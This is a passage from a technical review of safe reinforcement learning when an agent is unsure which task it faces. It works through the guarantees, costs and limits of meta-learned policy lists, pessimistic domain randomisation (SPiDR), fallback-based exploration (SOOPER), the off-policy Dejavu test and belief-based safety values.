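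The length of the list depends on the covering number $\mathcal C_\varepsilon(\mathcal D,\delta)$, the smallest number of tasks whose neighbourhoods together contain at least $1-\delta$ of the probability in the task distribution $\mathcal D$. Ye and colleagues count individual tasks, so they need a countable set. The covering number remains useful when tasks vary continuously, because one task on the list can represent a whole neighbourhood.

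### Mixing in a candidate

In deployment, the agent picks the candidate $\pi_l$ with the highest stored reward. The candidate may belong to a different task and be unsafe on this one, so the agent runs a mixture:

$$\pi_{l,m}=(1-\alpha_{l,m})\,\pi_s+\alpha_{l,m}\,\pi_l$$

The weight $\alpha_{l,m}$ starts at zero, and $m$ counts how often the agent has raised it. The proof relies on the mixture's value being the same weighted average of the two policies' values. This is true if the agent draws one of the two policies at the start of each episode and follows it to the end, but need not be true if the agent mixes the two at every step. A robot that can safely pass a pillar on either side might then combine half of each route and hit the pillar.

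The stored values mix in the same way, which gives predictions $u_{l,m}$ and $v_{l,m}$ for the mixture. After each episode, the agent discards the candidate if the average reward or the average constraint value differs from its prediction by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4K/\delta)}{n(1-\gamma)^2}}+\varepsilon(L+1)$$

where $n$ is now the number of episodes at the current weight. It then takes the next candidate and starts again from a weight of zero. If the predictions hold for

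$$n=\frac{32\ln(4K/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2\,v_{l,m}^2}$$

episodes, it raises the weight.

At a weight of zero the agent runs only the safe policy, which confirms that it really has a margin on the new task. After $n$ episodes the square root in the test equals a quarter of the predicted margin. The observed average can differ from the prediction by that much and from the truth by that much again, so the agent knows that the true margin is at least $v_s/2-\varepsilon(L+2)$. It knows nothing yet about the candidate, whose constraint value could be as low as $-1/(1-\gamma)$. The largest weight that is safe even in that case is

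$$\alpha_{l,1}=\frac{v_s-2\varepsilon(L+2)}{v_s-2\varepsilon(L+2)+2/(1-\gamma)}$$

This has the same form as the delivery robot's limit of 0.1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a margin of 1 and the largest $\varepsilon$ the theorem allows (about 0.00065), the agent has confirmed a margin of 0.375. The candidate could be 10 over the budget, so its weight is 0.375/10.375, or about 3.6 per cent.

For later increases the agent uses the observed cost of the mixture. A very bad candidate would have pushed this cost up, so each passed check limits how bad the candidate can be and makes a larger weight safe. The rule amounts to

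$$\frac{\alpha_{l,m+1}}{\alpha_{l,m}}=\frac{3v_s}{(2+\alpha_{l,m})\,v_s+(4L+9)\,\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the weight grows by almost half at each early update. In the example it grows by 18 per cent. Ni and Kamgarpour write the rule in closed form with powers of a factor $C_l=\frac23+\frac{(4L+9)\varepsilon}{3v_s}$. The main text of their first version, from January 2026, omits the $\varepsilon$, but the appendix proof includes it. The omission must be a misprint, because without the $\varepsilon$, $C_l$ would be 257 in the example instead of 0.83, and the weight would shrink.

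The weight can never exceed $1-(4L+9)\varepsilon/v_s$. In the example this limit is one half, so the agent would use the safe policy in at least half of its episodes, however long it ran. Raising the limit to 95 per cent requires an $\varepsilon$ one-tenth as large.

In a deployment of two million episodes with $\delta=0.001$, the agent runs only the safe policy for about 73,000 episodes before it tries the candidate once. For an insulin patient with one episode per day, that is 200 years. If the candidate uses its whole budget, the weight reaches 25 per cent after about 1.4 million episodes. An engineer could shorten the wait by choosing smaller constants, and the method might well remain safe, but the proof would no longer apply.

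Some of the waiting looks avoidable. The agent restarts its count for every new candidate, although data from the safe policy are equally valid for all of them. These data can also eliminate candidates at no risk. If the list predicts that the safe policy earns 6 on a dry floor and 4 on a wet one, the agent can rule out one of the floors without running either candidate. (The delivery robot has no such luck, because the detour has the same reward and cost in both tasks.)

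The order of the candidates also doesn't depend on how likely each task is. Suppose the right corridor gives a reward of 10.1 and the left one 10. The robot then always tests the right corridor first, even though it is the dangerous one in 95 per cent of deployments. Ye and colleagues suggest that Thompson sampling, which picks each policy with the probability that it is the best, might improve the unconstrained case. With constraints, Thompson sampling would also need the mixing rule.

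### What the theorem guarantees

Provided that $(8L+18)\varepsilon\le\xi$, two statements hold together with a probability of at least

$$1-26\delta-9\delta\ln\mathcal C_\varepsilon(\mathcal D,\delta)$$

Every policy that the agent runs in deployment is feasible, and its regret satisfies

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)\le\tilde{\mathcal O}\!\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\xi}\Big[\sqrt{\mathcal C K}+\frac{\varepsilon K}{1-\gamma}\Big]\right)$$

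Here $\mathcal C$ is the covering number, and $\tilde{\mathcal O}$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. Per episode, the square-root term becomes negligible as $K$ grows. The term proportional to $K$ remains, mainly because the best candidate on the list was computed for a neighbouring task rather than the real one. In the example, where no policy can earn more than 10, the theory guarantees only that this candidate is within about 5.4 of the optimum. Good performance therefore requires a finer list than safety does. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.5 would require training with an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.00006.

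The failure probability includes not only the chance of unlucky samples but also a chance of about $6\delta$ that the new task has no neighbour on the list. The theorem does not apply to such a task, so the safe policy may be unsafe there. With a covering number of 1,000, a 95 per cent guarantee requires $\delta$ to be at most about 0.00057, so up to one task in 300 may be uncovered. If one insulin patient in a thousand has an unusual metabolism, training may leave that type out. The guarantee is stricter than an average over tasks, but it still holds only for most tasks.

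A small $\delta$ also means that training must sample many tasks. With these numbers and a list of about 1,000 entries, it would need roughly 100 billion tasks to meet its stopping rule. A designer who knows that the tasks differ in a single number can instead space 1,000 values evenly over its range. For families with a less obvious structure, the procedure as written looks impractical.

"Feasible" also has a limited meaning here. The mixture is feasible only because the random draw counts as part of the policy. At a weight of 3.6 per cent, the agent runs the untested candidate for the whole of about one episode in 28, and the expected cost in those episodes may be far above the budget. Once the draw selects the candidate, the agent is running a policy that it has not shown to be safe, and cautious doses on other days do not protect a patient who receives the candidate's doses that day.

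Ni and Kamgarpour use stronger wording outside the paper. In their conference slides, they describe safe exploration as "no constraint violation during interaction with the test task", and in their summary for lay readers they speak of never violating safety during learning. Both descriptions are correct if the constraint is the limit on expected cost, but individual episodes may still go over the budget.

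If the harm is an injury, the budget has to be very small, so the margin must be small too. The number of episodes before the first increase grows with the inverse square of the margin, so reducing the margin from 1 to 0.1 multiplies that number by 100.

### Comparison with learning from scratch

If the aim is a final policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, the agent needs

$$\tilde{\mathcal O}\!\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^5}\cdot\frac{\mathcal C}{(\xi\varepsilon)^2}\right)$$

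samples, each of which is a single step in the environment. From here on, $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy of the final policy, and $\mathcal C$ counts neighbourhoods of the much smaller radius $\xi\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3$.

Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with two methods that also explore safely from a known safe policy but have no meta-training. DOPE+, by Yu and colleagues (2025), estimates the new task's transition probabilities and plans with pessimistic costs and optimistic rewards. LB-SGD, which Ni and Kamgarpour analysed in 2023, works without a model.

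| Method | Steps needed, without constants and logarithms | What the bound depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ni and Kamgarpour's list | $\xi^{-2}\varepsilon^{-2}(1-\gamma)^{-5}\,\mathcal C$ | Number of different tasks |
| DOPE+ | $\xi^{-2}\varepsilon^{-2}(1-\gamma)^{-6}\,\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^2\lvert\mathcal A\rvert$ | Numbers of states and actions |
| LB-SGD | $\min\{\xi^{-6},\varepsilon^{-6}\}\,(1-\gamma)^{-22}$ | Neither |

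The list has a smaller upper bound than DOPE+ if the covering number is below $\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^2\lvert\mathcal A\rvert/(1-\gamma)$. For a board with 49 squares, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this threshold is about 96,000. The bound for LB-SGD has no term for problem size, but with $\gamma=0.9$ the last factor alone is $10^{22}$. These are proven upper bounds, so they are a better guide to how each method scales than to how many steps it takes in practice.

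### Whether any algorithm could be faster

Ni and Kamgarpour prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to constants and logarithmic factors. For some distributions of tasks, any algorithm needs at least that many samples to return a feasible policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

The proof adapts a construction by Vaswani and colleagues (2022) for a single constrained problem. The agent starts at the root of a binary tree, and each path leads to a different gate, one for each task. The tasks are equally likely. Each alternative task differs from a common reference task in a single transition probability behind its own gate, and the difference is so small that the agent must take many samples there to detect it. Samples taken behind one gate give no information about the others, so the total number of samples needed is proportional to the number of tasks.

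The lower bound applies even to an algorithm that may query any action in any state and violate the constraint while it learns, as long as the policy it returns is feasible. The upper bound holds for an agent that only runs feasible policies. So on the hardest families, keeping every policy feasible increases the number of samples by at most constant and logarithmic factors. Most of the samples appear to be needed to estimate costs precisely enough to return a policy that is strictly within budget, which the unrestricted algorithm also has to do.

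Safe exploration reduces the reward earned during learning. For the variant of PCE that checks costs but runs candidates directly, the main part of the regret bound is $\sqrt{\mathcal C K}/(1-\gamma)$. Mixing multiplies this by $1/((1-\gamma)\xi)$, which is 10 in the example and grows as the margin shrinks. If the bounds reflect what really happens, a safe agent may therefore lose up to about ten times as much reward while it learns as one that runs candidates directly.

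The two bounds match only for the worst families with a given covering number. In the tree, the number of states grows with the number of tasks, and the tasks share no structure the agent could use. Many real families are easier. For example, if all tasks differ in floor friction, every step the robot takes anywhere gives evidence about every task, and an algorithm that used this evidence could be much faster. Following Mutti and Tamar (2024), Ni and Kamgarpour suggest studying such structural assumptions in future work.

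### When tasks differ in several ways at once

The covering number is small for families of tasks that vary along one dimension, but it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose each task is described by $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, such as transition probabilities, and the distance between two tasks is the largest difference in any of these numbers. With $\gamma=0.9$, a margin of 1 and a desired accuracy of 0.5, each neighbourhood has a radius of 0.0005. A cover then needs 1,000 tasks in one dimension, a million in two and a billion in three. On the board with 49 squares, learning from scratch with DOPE+ already has the better bound when tasks differ in two numbers.

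A more concentrated distribution shortens the list. If the parameters are normally distributed, halving the standard deviation roughly halves the number of values needed per dimension. A large or continuous state space also favours the list, since the bound for DOPE+ grows with the square of the number of states and the bound for the list doesn't depend on the number of states. But a walking robot may face an unknown load, unknown friction and different wear in each joint. With ten such parameters, the list is infeasible at this accuracy. Even if only a hundredth of each parameter's range matters, ten values per dimension still make ten billion tasks.

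Accuracy has a similar effect. With one parameter, the covering number is inversely proportional to the desired accuracy $\varepsilon$, so the total number of steps grows as $\varepsilon^{-3}$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for learning from scratch. In the example, the list loses its advantage when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.005. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that, without constraints, training gives the agent a head start that matters less the more precisely the task must be solved. A practical system could switch to learning from scratch once the list has supplied a good policy, although the theorem does not cover this combination.

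### The test on a small board

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm on a simulated seven-by-seven grid. The agent has to reach a goal square, where it collects a reward of 10 at every step, and each entry into a red square incurs a cost of 10. The discounted cost per episode may not exceed 1.5. The tasks differ only in a noise level $i$. The agent moves as intended with probability $1-i$ and in a random direction otherwise. When the noise is low, the best policy takes a shortcut up the fourth column, between red squares in the third and fifth columns. When the noise is high, it goes the long way around the edge of the grid.

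They drew noise levels from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a second parameter of 0.03, cut off at 0 and 0.5. If the second parameter is the standard deviation, 95 per cent of the noise levels lie between 0.24 and 0.36, so the tasks are quite similar. If it is the variance, the noise levels spread over most of the range.

This is the test in which SafeMeta stayed safe but lost more reward. DOPE+ and LB-SGD also stayed within the budget, and the list method had about half the regret of the best of the three competitors. The list method's advantage over DOPE+ and LB-SGD should come from its stored candidates, because both started from the same safe policy as it did.

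This case favours the method. The family has one parameter, so the list can be short. The board is small enough for linear programming to compute the optimal policy for each noise level exactly. The safe policy was also easy to find, because it only had to be feasible at the highest noise level. Few real families have a single worst member for which any safe policy is also safe for all the others. The insulin patients don't, if both high and low readings count as dangerous.

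An agent can stay within the budget and still enter red squares. An episode in which it enters a single red square, on its fifth move, has a discounted cost of about 5.9. A policy could do this in a quarter of all episodes and still be feasible.

The result is also weak evidence for the theorem. On the theorem's scale, where a single step costs at most 1, the budget is 0.15, so no policy can have a margin above 0.15. With that margin, the agent would have to run the safe policy for more than 2.5 million episodes before trying a candidate. Unless the experiment ran for longer than that, it used looser constants than the proof requires, and the absence of safety violations shows that the method can be safe on this board without the proof's precautions.

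Estimating the noise directly would be simpler and might work better than the list method, which uses only the totals of each episode. The agent can see whether each move went as intended, so it could estimate the noise while following the safe policy. About 3,100 moves would be enough to estimate a noise level near 0.3 with a standard error of 0.01, at no additional risk. Comparing the list method with an agent that did this would show how much of the remaining regret is due to the safety requirement.

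## What if the real task differs from the training tasks?

The methods covered so far that guarantee safe exploration assume that the first policy is safe on the real task and that the training tasks resemble it. Ni and Kamgarpour state the second assumption more precisely: the real task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. In practice, an engineer picks that distribution, for instance by setting a range for floor friction, and the friction of a real floor may fall outside that range. A simulator can also leave out a physical effect, such as tyre grip, and then no choice of parameters reproduces the real task.

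Confidence that the first policy is safe can come from an action that engineers know to be harmless, such as stopping, from a controller's record on the real system, or from training against the worst simulated task. The last source depends on the accuracy of the simulator, and therefore on the assumption about the training tasks.

### Pessimistic training over randomised simulators

Engineers usually prepare for an inexact simulator with domain randomisation. They draw masses, frictions or motor strengths at random and train one policy on all the resulting simulators. To make the policy safer, they can limit its average cost across the simulators. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail even when every simulator is close to reality.

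In their example, an agent chooses once between two actions. Either action leads to a harmless state or to a bad one, which gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step. Suppose the first action leads to the bad state with probability 0.51 in every simulator and 0.52 in reality. For the second action, these probabilities are 0.50 and 0.51. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a budget of 4.59, the agent learns to choose the first action, because it earns more reward and its simulated cost just meets the budget. Its real cost is 4.68, which exceeds the budget. All the simulators share the same error, so changing how often training uses each one does not help.

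SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization) is based on a bound for this error. If $\xi$ stands for the parameters of a simulator, the real cost of any policy satisfies

$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_c^{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D_W(s,a)\big]$$

The first term is the average simulated cost. $D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the simulator's predicted next states would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. The inner average is over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the simulator. $L$ limits how much the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit.

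Nobody can compute $D_W$ without data from the real system, so SPiDR substitutes the disagreement between simulators. From the same state and action, $n$ simulators with different parameters each produce a next state. Training then uses the cost

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a),\qquad v(s,a)=\sum_{j}\mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

where $s'_{i,j}$ is component $j$ of the state that simulator $i$ predicts. Suppose four simulators predict that a robot will move 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres in the next step. The variance is 0.005. If it drives faster and they predict 3.2, 3.8, 4.2 and 4.8 metres, the variance is 0.34. With $\lambda=2$, the first step adds 0.01 to the cost and the second 0.68, so the policy learns to go slowly where the simulators disagree. The rest of the training stays the same, and any CMDP solver can do it.

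The main theorem follows from the bound. If the penalty is at least as large as the error term for the least accurate simulator, every policy that stays within the budget on the penalised cost also stays within it in reality. Whether $\lambda v$ is that large is a separate question, for which As and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\max_\xi D_W\le k_1 v+k_2\varepsilon+k_3 n^{-1/2}+k_4 n^{-1}$$

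Here $k_1$ to $k_4$ are constants (apart from logarithms of $n$), and $\varepsilon$ limits the KL divergence between the real dynamics and the average simulator. Using more simulators shrinks the last two terms but not the one with $\varepsilon$. The theorem assumes that the predictions have some minimum spread, so a large enough $\lambda$ can cover all the terms. But the right $\lambda$ depends on $\varepsilon$, which the designer doesn't know. In the example with two actions, only $\lambda=0.36$ works. A smaller value lets the policy pick the first action some of the time, and a larger one leaves no policy within the budget. The KL divergence is infinite if the real system can reach a state that no simulator can produce, so the theorem doesn't cover a physical effect that is missing from all the simulators.

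### How SPiDR performed on simulated and real robots

As and colleagues first trained policies in one set of simulators and tested them in another, on six tasks. They fixed some parameters in training and varied them only in the tests, such as the torso length of a two-legged walker. SPiDR stayed within the budget on all six tasks, while policies trained on a single simulator or with plain domain randomisation exceeded it on all six. On a simulated race car, whose training simulator had no tyre forces, only SPiDR stayed within the budget. Plain domain randomisation remained unsafe even when the training range for the throttle parameter was widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. As and colleagues varied the size of the ensemble on three tasks and found that eight simulators were enough.

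They then tested the policies on two real robots, a fast remote-controlled car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. The car had to reach a goal behind obstacles, and the cost of a collision grew with the car's kinetic energy. The Go1 had to follow speed commands, with a cost of 1 whenever a joint came too close to its limit. On both robots, SPiDR kept the measured cost within the budget. Policies trained with plain domain randomisation exceeded the budget by a wide margin, although they had met it in simulation. They also earned less reward on the car because they often overshot the goal.

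On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. RAMU, a robust method from Queeney and Benosman, followed the commands in 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest. The comparison is a little unfair because RAMU trained on a single simulator without randomisation, a point As and colleagues make.

This is some of the best physical evidence in the field, but As and colleagues ran each policy only five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. Ten trials without a fall are still consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true fall rate as high as 26 per cent.

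The transfer also depends on real data more than the term "zero-shot" suggests. As and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda$ on the real system, starting with a large value and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first deployment is safe if the initial value is large enough, which the designer has to judge from experience. Training with a tighter budget is simpler, but it did not work on the car. Even with a training budget of zero, the real cost was too high, partly because the solver could not reach zero cost in simulation.

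SPiDR produces one fixed policy. Suppose the delivery robot's simulators are tasks A and B, and a dangerous corridor leads to a collision state with a cost of 10. If 1 stands for a collision and 0 for none, the variance for the left corridor is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Setting $\lambda=200$ then raises the average cost of going left from 0.5 to 10, so the robot may go left in one episode out of ten, which is feasible in both tasks. But the robot never raises that probability, however many safe trips it makes. In task A it loses 7.2 reward in every episode, whereas the adaptive robot described earlier lost 72 reward only once.

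### When no single policy suits every task

Any policy that must be safe on every task in a family earns less because it has to allow for the most extreme tasks. The delivery robot that enters each corridor with probability 0.1 earns an average of 3.6 per episode, while a robot that knew its task would earn 10.

If the family is wide enough, no such policy exists. Suppose an insulin dose must lower a patient's glucose by 50 to 100 units. A patient whose glucose falls by 10 per unit of insulin needs a dose between 5 and 10, while one whose glucose falls by 50 per unit needs a dose between 1 and 2. Each patient has a range of safe doses, but no dose is safe for both. Choosing at random does not help, for the same reason as in the example of the two corridors once the detour is removed.

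A common safe dose exists only if the most sensitive patient responds at most twice as strongly as the least sensitive one. With falls of 20 and 40 per unit, the only common safe dose is 2.5, which leaves no margin. More variety among tasks makes the problem worse. If each of ten tasks has only one safe action, which is unsafe in the other nine, the best random choice is unsafe 90 per cent of the time in every task.

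Worst-case training cannot solve this because none of the policies it searches is safe. When the penalised problem has no solution, As and colleagues see only two remedies, improving the simulator or learning safely on the real system. But SPiDR and the list method only consider policies that look at the current state, so a policy that also uses the history may still be safe. Suppose the insulin can be given in several small doses. A first dose of 1 unit lowers glucose by 10 in one patient and by 50 in the other, which is safe for both and shows which patient is being treated. As and colleagues note that policies with access to the history are the complete class for randomised simulators, and that they left them out for simplicity.

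### Improving a cautious policy on the real system

Where a safe policy does exist, it can serve as a starting point for learning. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, propose an algorithm, SOOPER, that takes a cautious policy $\hat\pi$ from a simulator or from recorded data and improves it on the real system. They call this policy the prior. After each episode, SOOPER updates a model of the dynamics, which also estimates its own uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$. The model gives a pessimistic estimate of what it would cost to take an action $a$ and follow the prior from then on:

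$$Q_n(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big]$$

At each step of a real episode, the agent takes the action that its new policy proposes only if

$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t\,Q_n(s_t,a_t)<d$$

and otherwise follows the prior. Leaving discounting aside, suppose the budget is 5 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 2. If $Q_n$ is 2.5, the total is 4.5 and the agent may act. If it is 3.5, the prior takes over. The rule works because an action passes only if the agent could take it, return to the prior for the rest of the episode, and still expect to stay within the budget.

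The new policy trains inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends as soon as the rule would switch to the prior, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of what the prior would earn from that point on. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations that trigger the switch when it can do better without the prior. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which leads it to collect data that reduce the uncertainty, so the rule allows more actions.

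Exploring with the fallback rule can incur much less cost than the list method, which draws a policy at the start of an episode and runs it to the end. Suppose the delivery robot's corridor is 10 metres long and its cost builds up at 1 per metre. Going 40 centimetres in and coming back incurs a cost of at most 0.8, which is within the budget of 1 in both tasks. In task B, the robot could find out that the corridor is dangerous at a cost of 0.8 instead of 10. But if the whole cost of 10 can fall at the first step, the rule always rejects the corridor.

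Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode's policy is feasible with high probability, and that the regret over $N$ episodes is at most of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics and grows with $N$. This bound guarantees that regret per episode shrinks only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, which requires very smooth dynamics.

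Both results require a prior that is feasible for every dynamics the initial model allows, and a model whose error bounds always contain the truth. The prior must also be random enough to take any action occasionally. The proof probably relies on this last condition to show that the agent eventually learns about every useful action. If the prior always takes the detour, the delivery robot learns nothing about the corridors. A prior that goes left with probability 0.05 has an expected cost of 0.5 in task B, and the robot goes left in one of every 20 episodes on average.

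The implementation replaces the model from the theory with an ensemble of neural networks and treats $\lambda$ as a setting to tune. Wendl and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks with priors that SPiDR had trained under different dynamics. On all five, SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout learning, and it matched or beat every competitor that also stayed within the budget. On a navigation task, SOOPER reached near-optimal performance with each of three priors that differed in caution. In another test, a hand-written rule that stops the robot worked as a safe prior to fall back on, but SOOPER learned more slowly than with a trained prior, which could already do part of the task.

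The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to pass three tyres to reach a goal. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward and kept the average measured cost within the budget at every stage of learning. It also succeeded with a prior trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving. This is direct evidence that an agent can learn on a real machine without exceeding an expected-cost budget, though the test covered only one car and one course. SOOPER does no meta-learning, so the result does not show that training on many tasks would make such learning faster.

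### Testing a new policy on old data

A designer who distrusts the simulator can still use it to propose policies, provided that something else decides whether to deploy them. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, present a test for this purpose called Dejavu. The agent keeps running a policy $\pi$ that is already safe, and the test uses its recorded episodes to estimate what a candidate $\tilde\pi$ would cost:

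$$X=\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

If the current policy goes left in 5 per cent of episodes and the candidate would in 10 per cent, each recorded trip to the left counts twice. Dejavu computes an upper confidence bound on the average of $X$ and deploys the candidate once the bound is below the cost limit. The bound is valid at every sample size, so Dejavu can check it repeatedly and stop testing as soon as the candidate passes.

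This means the agent no longer has to run a policy hundreds of times to show that it is safe to run. The guarantee also holds however bad the simulator is, because the test rejects the poor candidates that a poor simulator produces. The allowed error is spread over all future tests, so the probability that any deployed policy ever exceeds the limit stays below a fixed value, 10 per cent in the experiments.

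However, the candidate must stay close to the current policy. If it is 10 per cent more likely than the current policy to take each action in a recorded episode of 100 steps, the final weight is nearly 14,000. Dejavu caps the weights, but when the cap takes effect, the estimated cost is too low and the candidate looks safer than it is. An operator can notice this because the average capped weight falls below 1.

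The test needs a lot of data too. Suppose an episode's cost is at most 25, the weights are capped at 4, the limit is 2 and the candidate's true cost is 1. By Tangri and Calliess's lower bound, the first test takes at least 780 episodes on average with the experiments' settings. In their three simulated environments, Dejavu had up to 10 million steps of data from the target environment. It stayed within its guarantee and got more reward than SPiDR, which used no data from the target environment. Constrained policy optimisation applied directly in the target environment got the most reward but often deployed policies whose cost was above the limit.

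Dejavu still needs a safe first policy. Tangri and Calliess allow the operator to verify the policy's safety statistically, but the data come from running it on the real system, so if it is unsafe, the harm happens during the verification.

### Outside the training range

The guarantees fail under different conditions, and some failures are easier to notice than others.

| Method | What must be true of the real task | What could reveal that it is not |
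|---|---|---|
| Xu and Zhu's update | The meta-policy is feasible | Measured costs above the budget |
| Ni and Kamgarpour's list | A training task on the list is very similar | Rewards or costs that match no prediction |
| SPiDR | The penalty exceeds the simulators' error | Nothing in the method, which collects no real data |
| SOOPER | The prior is feasible and the model's error bounds hold | Movements outside the predicted range |
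| Dejavu | The first policy is feasible and the dynamics stay fixed | Measured costs above the limit |

Leaving the training range does not by itself make a policy unsafe. SPiDR's simulated tests included parameter values it had never trained on, and SOOPER stayed within budget when Wendl and colleagues added noise of up to 0.25 to actions between −1 and 1, although the priors had trained without any. A cautious policy can evidently absorb a moderate surprise. These results don't tell a designer how large a surprise it can absorb on a new system. (Agents that adapt from their history alone have their own tests on unfamiliar tasks, which a later section covers.)

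How soon an agent can detect an unfamiliar task depends on what it measures. If it tracks only total costs, it may need hundreds of episodes to notice a small excess, and it exceeds the budget on average throughout them. An agent that predicts each movement can be much quicker. If every simulator predicts that a robot will slide less than 5 centimetres and it slides 30, a single step shows that something is wrong. But accurate predictions in familiar states are little evidence about states the robot has not visited. And if the difference appears only after the dangerous action, as with the delivery robot's corridors, no agent can detect it safely.

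An agent that detects a mismatch can safely return to the prior only if the prior's safety does not depend on the simulator that proved wrong. A tested emergency stop meets that condition, but a policy trained for the worst simulated task may not. As and colleagues propose combining simulator-trained policies with safe exploration on the real system, which is what SOOPER does. Tangri and Calliess list changing dynamics as an open problem, since a policy that passed its test last year may be unsafe on a worn machine. An operator could keep applying Tangri and Calliess's statistical check to the deployed policy's costs, but it would raise an alarm only after the costs had risen.

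## How can an agent stay safe while unsure which task it faces?

A policy that has to be safe on every task stays equally cautious throughout deployment, although the agent usually learns more about its task as it goes. To use what it learns, the agent needs a notion of safety that changes with its belief about the task. Suppose a robot is driving towards a glass door one metre away. It can stop within half a metre on a dry floor but needs a metre and a half on a wet one. If it is 99 per cent sure that the floor is dry, braking now will almost certainly prevent a collision. If it thinks wet and dry are equally likely, the chance is only one half, even though its position and speed are the same. Safety in this sense is a judgement based on the available evidence, and it can be wrong because the robot's belief does not change how the floor behaves.

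### Safety as a function of belief

Li and colleagues turn this idea into a quantity that an agent can learn. They call the pair of physical state and belief, $(s,b)$, the information state. It keeps everything in the history that matters for a decision, so the agent loses nothing by choosing its actions from the information state alone. The safety value of an action is the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state if it takes the action now and then follows a policy $\pi$:

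$$Q_h^{\pi}(s,b,a)=\Pr(\tau=\infty\mid s,b,a,\pi)$$

Here $\tau$ is the time of the first violation, and $\tau=\infty$ means that none ever happens.

The highest achievable safety value, $Q_h^*$, satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action now through the values available one step later:

$$Q_h^*(s,b,a)=g(s)\sum_{o}\Big[\sum_z b(z)\,O_z(o\mid s,a)\Big]\max_{a'}Q_h^*(s',b',a')$$

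The factor $g(s)$ is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 otherwise. The observation $o$ consists of the reward, the next state $s'$ and a reading of the constraint, and $b'$ is the belief updated by Bayes' rule. The inner sum averages the probability of the observation over the tasks, weighted by the current belief.

The equation requires the agent to know at every step whether its current state is safe. Li and colleagues ensure this by including the constraint reading in each observation. This is possible when a robot can measure its own speed, but a doctor may not learn until much later that a dose did harm.

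Because the next belief appears on the right-hand side, the safety value gives credit for information. Take the delivery robot from earlier, which is 95 per cent sure that the left corridor is the safe one, and suppose it has no detour. Going left at once has a safety value of 0.95. Suppose the robot can again listen at the left door, this time more than once, with the same chances of a noise at each attempt (0.8 if the corridor is dangerous, 0.1 if it is safe). Listening once doesn't help, since the robot would still go left after a noise. If it listens twice and goes right only after two noises, it stays safe with probability

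$$0.95\times 0.99+0.05\times 0.64=0.9725$$

A policy trained on this value would therefore learn to listen before it enters, without any separate bonus for exploration.

### Why the equation needs a discount

The Bellman equation is a flawed training rule because it can have wrong solutions. A robot that can stand still safely forever has a true safety value of 1. But the equation for this state only requires the value now to equal the value one step later, so 0.3 satisfies it as well as 1 does. A value of zero everywhere is also a solution. A neural network that starts with wrong values may therefore never correct them.

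Mathematicians say that such an update is not a contraction. A contraction brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor each time, so repeated updates end at the same answer wherever they start. Li and colleagues obtain one by adding a safety discount factor $\gamma_h$ between 0 and 1:

$$Q(s,b,a)=g(s)\Big[(1-\gamma_h)+\gamma_h\sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid s,b,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',b',a')\Big]$$

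For the robot standing still, the equation is now $Q=(1-\gamma_h)+\gamma_h Q$, and its only solution is 1.

The discounted value can still be read as a probability. If the episode ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma_h$, whatever the agent does, the value is the probability that the episode ends before the first violation. With $\gamma_h=0.99$, an episode lasts about a hundred steps on average. As $\gamma_h$ approaches 1, the discounted value of any fixed policy approaches the probability of staying safe forever, but learning slows. Halving the largest error takes about 69 rounds of updates with $\gamma_h=0.99$ and about 690 with 0.999.

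For any policy, the discounted value is at least as high as the probability of staying safe forever, so it can overstate safety. An agent with one chance in 10,000 of a violation at every step will eventually have one, so its probability of staying safe forever is zero, but with $\gamma_h=0.99$ its discounted value is 0.9902. A collision that is certain to happen after 459 steps also gives a value just above 0.99. The value falls as the collision gets closer, but whether the agent can still avoid it by then depends on the system. A heavy vehicle needs a longer warning than a small robot, and therefore a larger $\gamma_h$.

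### What a threshold permits

Li and colleagues let the agent take an action only if its safety value is at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number that the designer chooses. With the detour open again, the delivery robot can always stay safe, but a threshold of 0.99 blocks the left corridor, while 0.9 allows it. At 0.99, the robot never leaves the detour unless it has another source of information.

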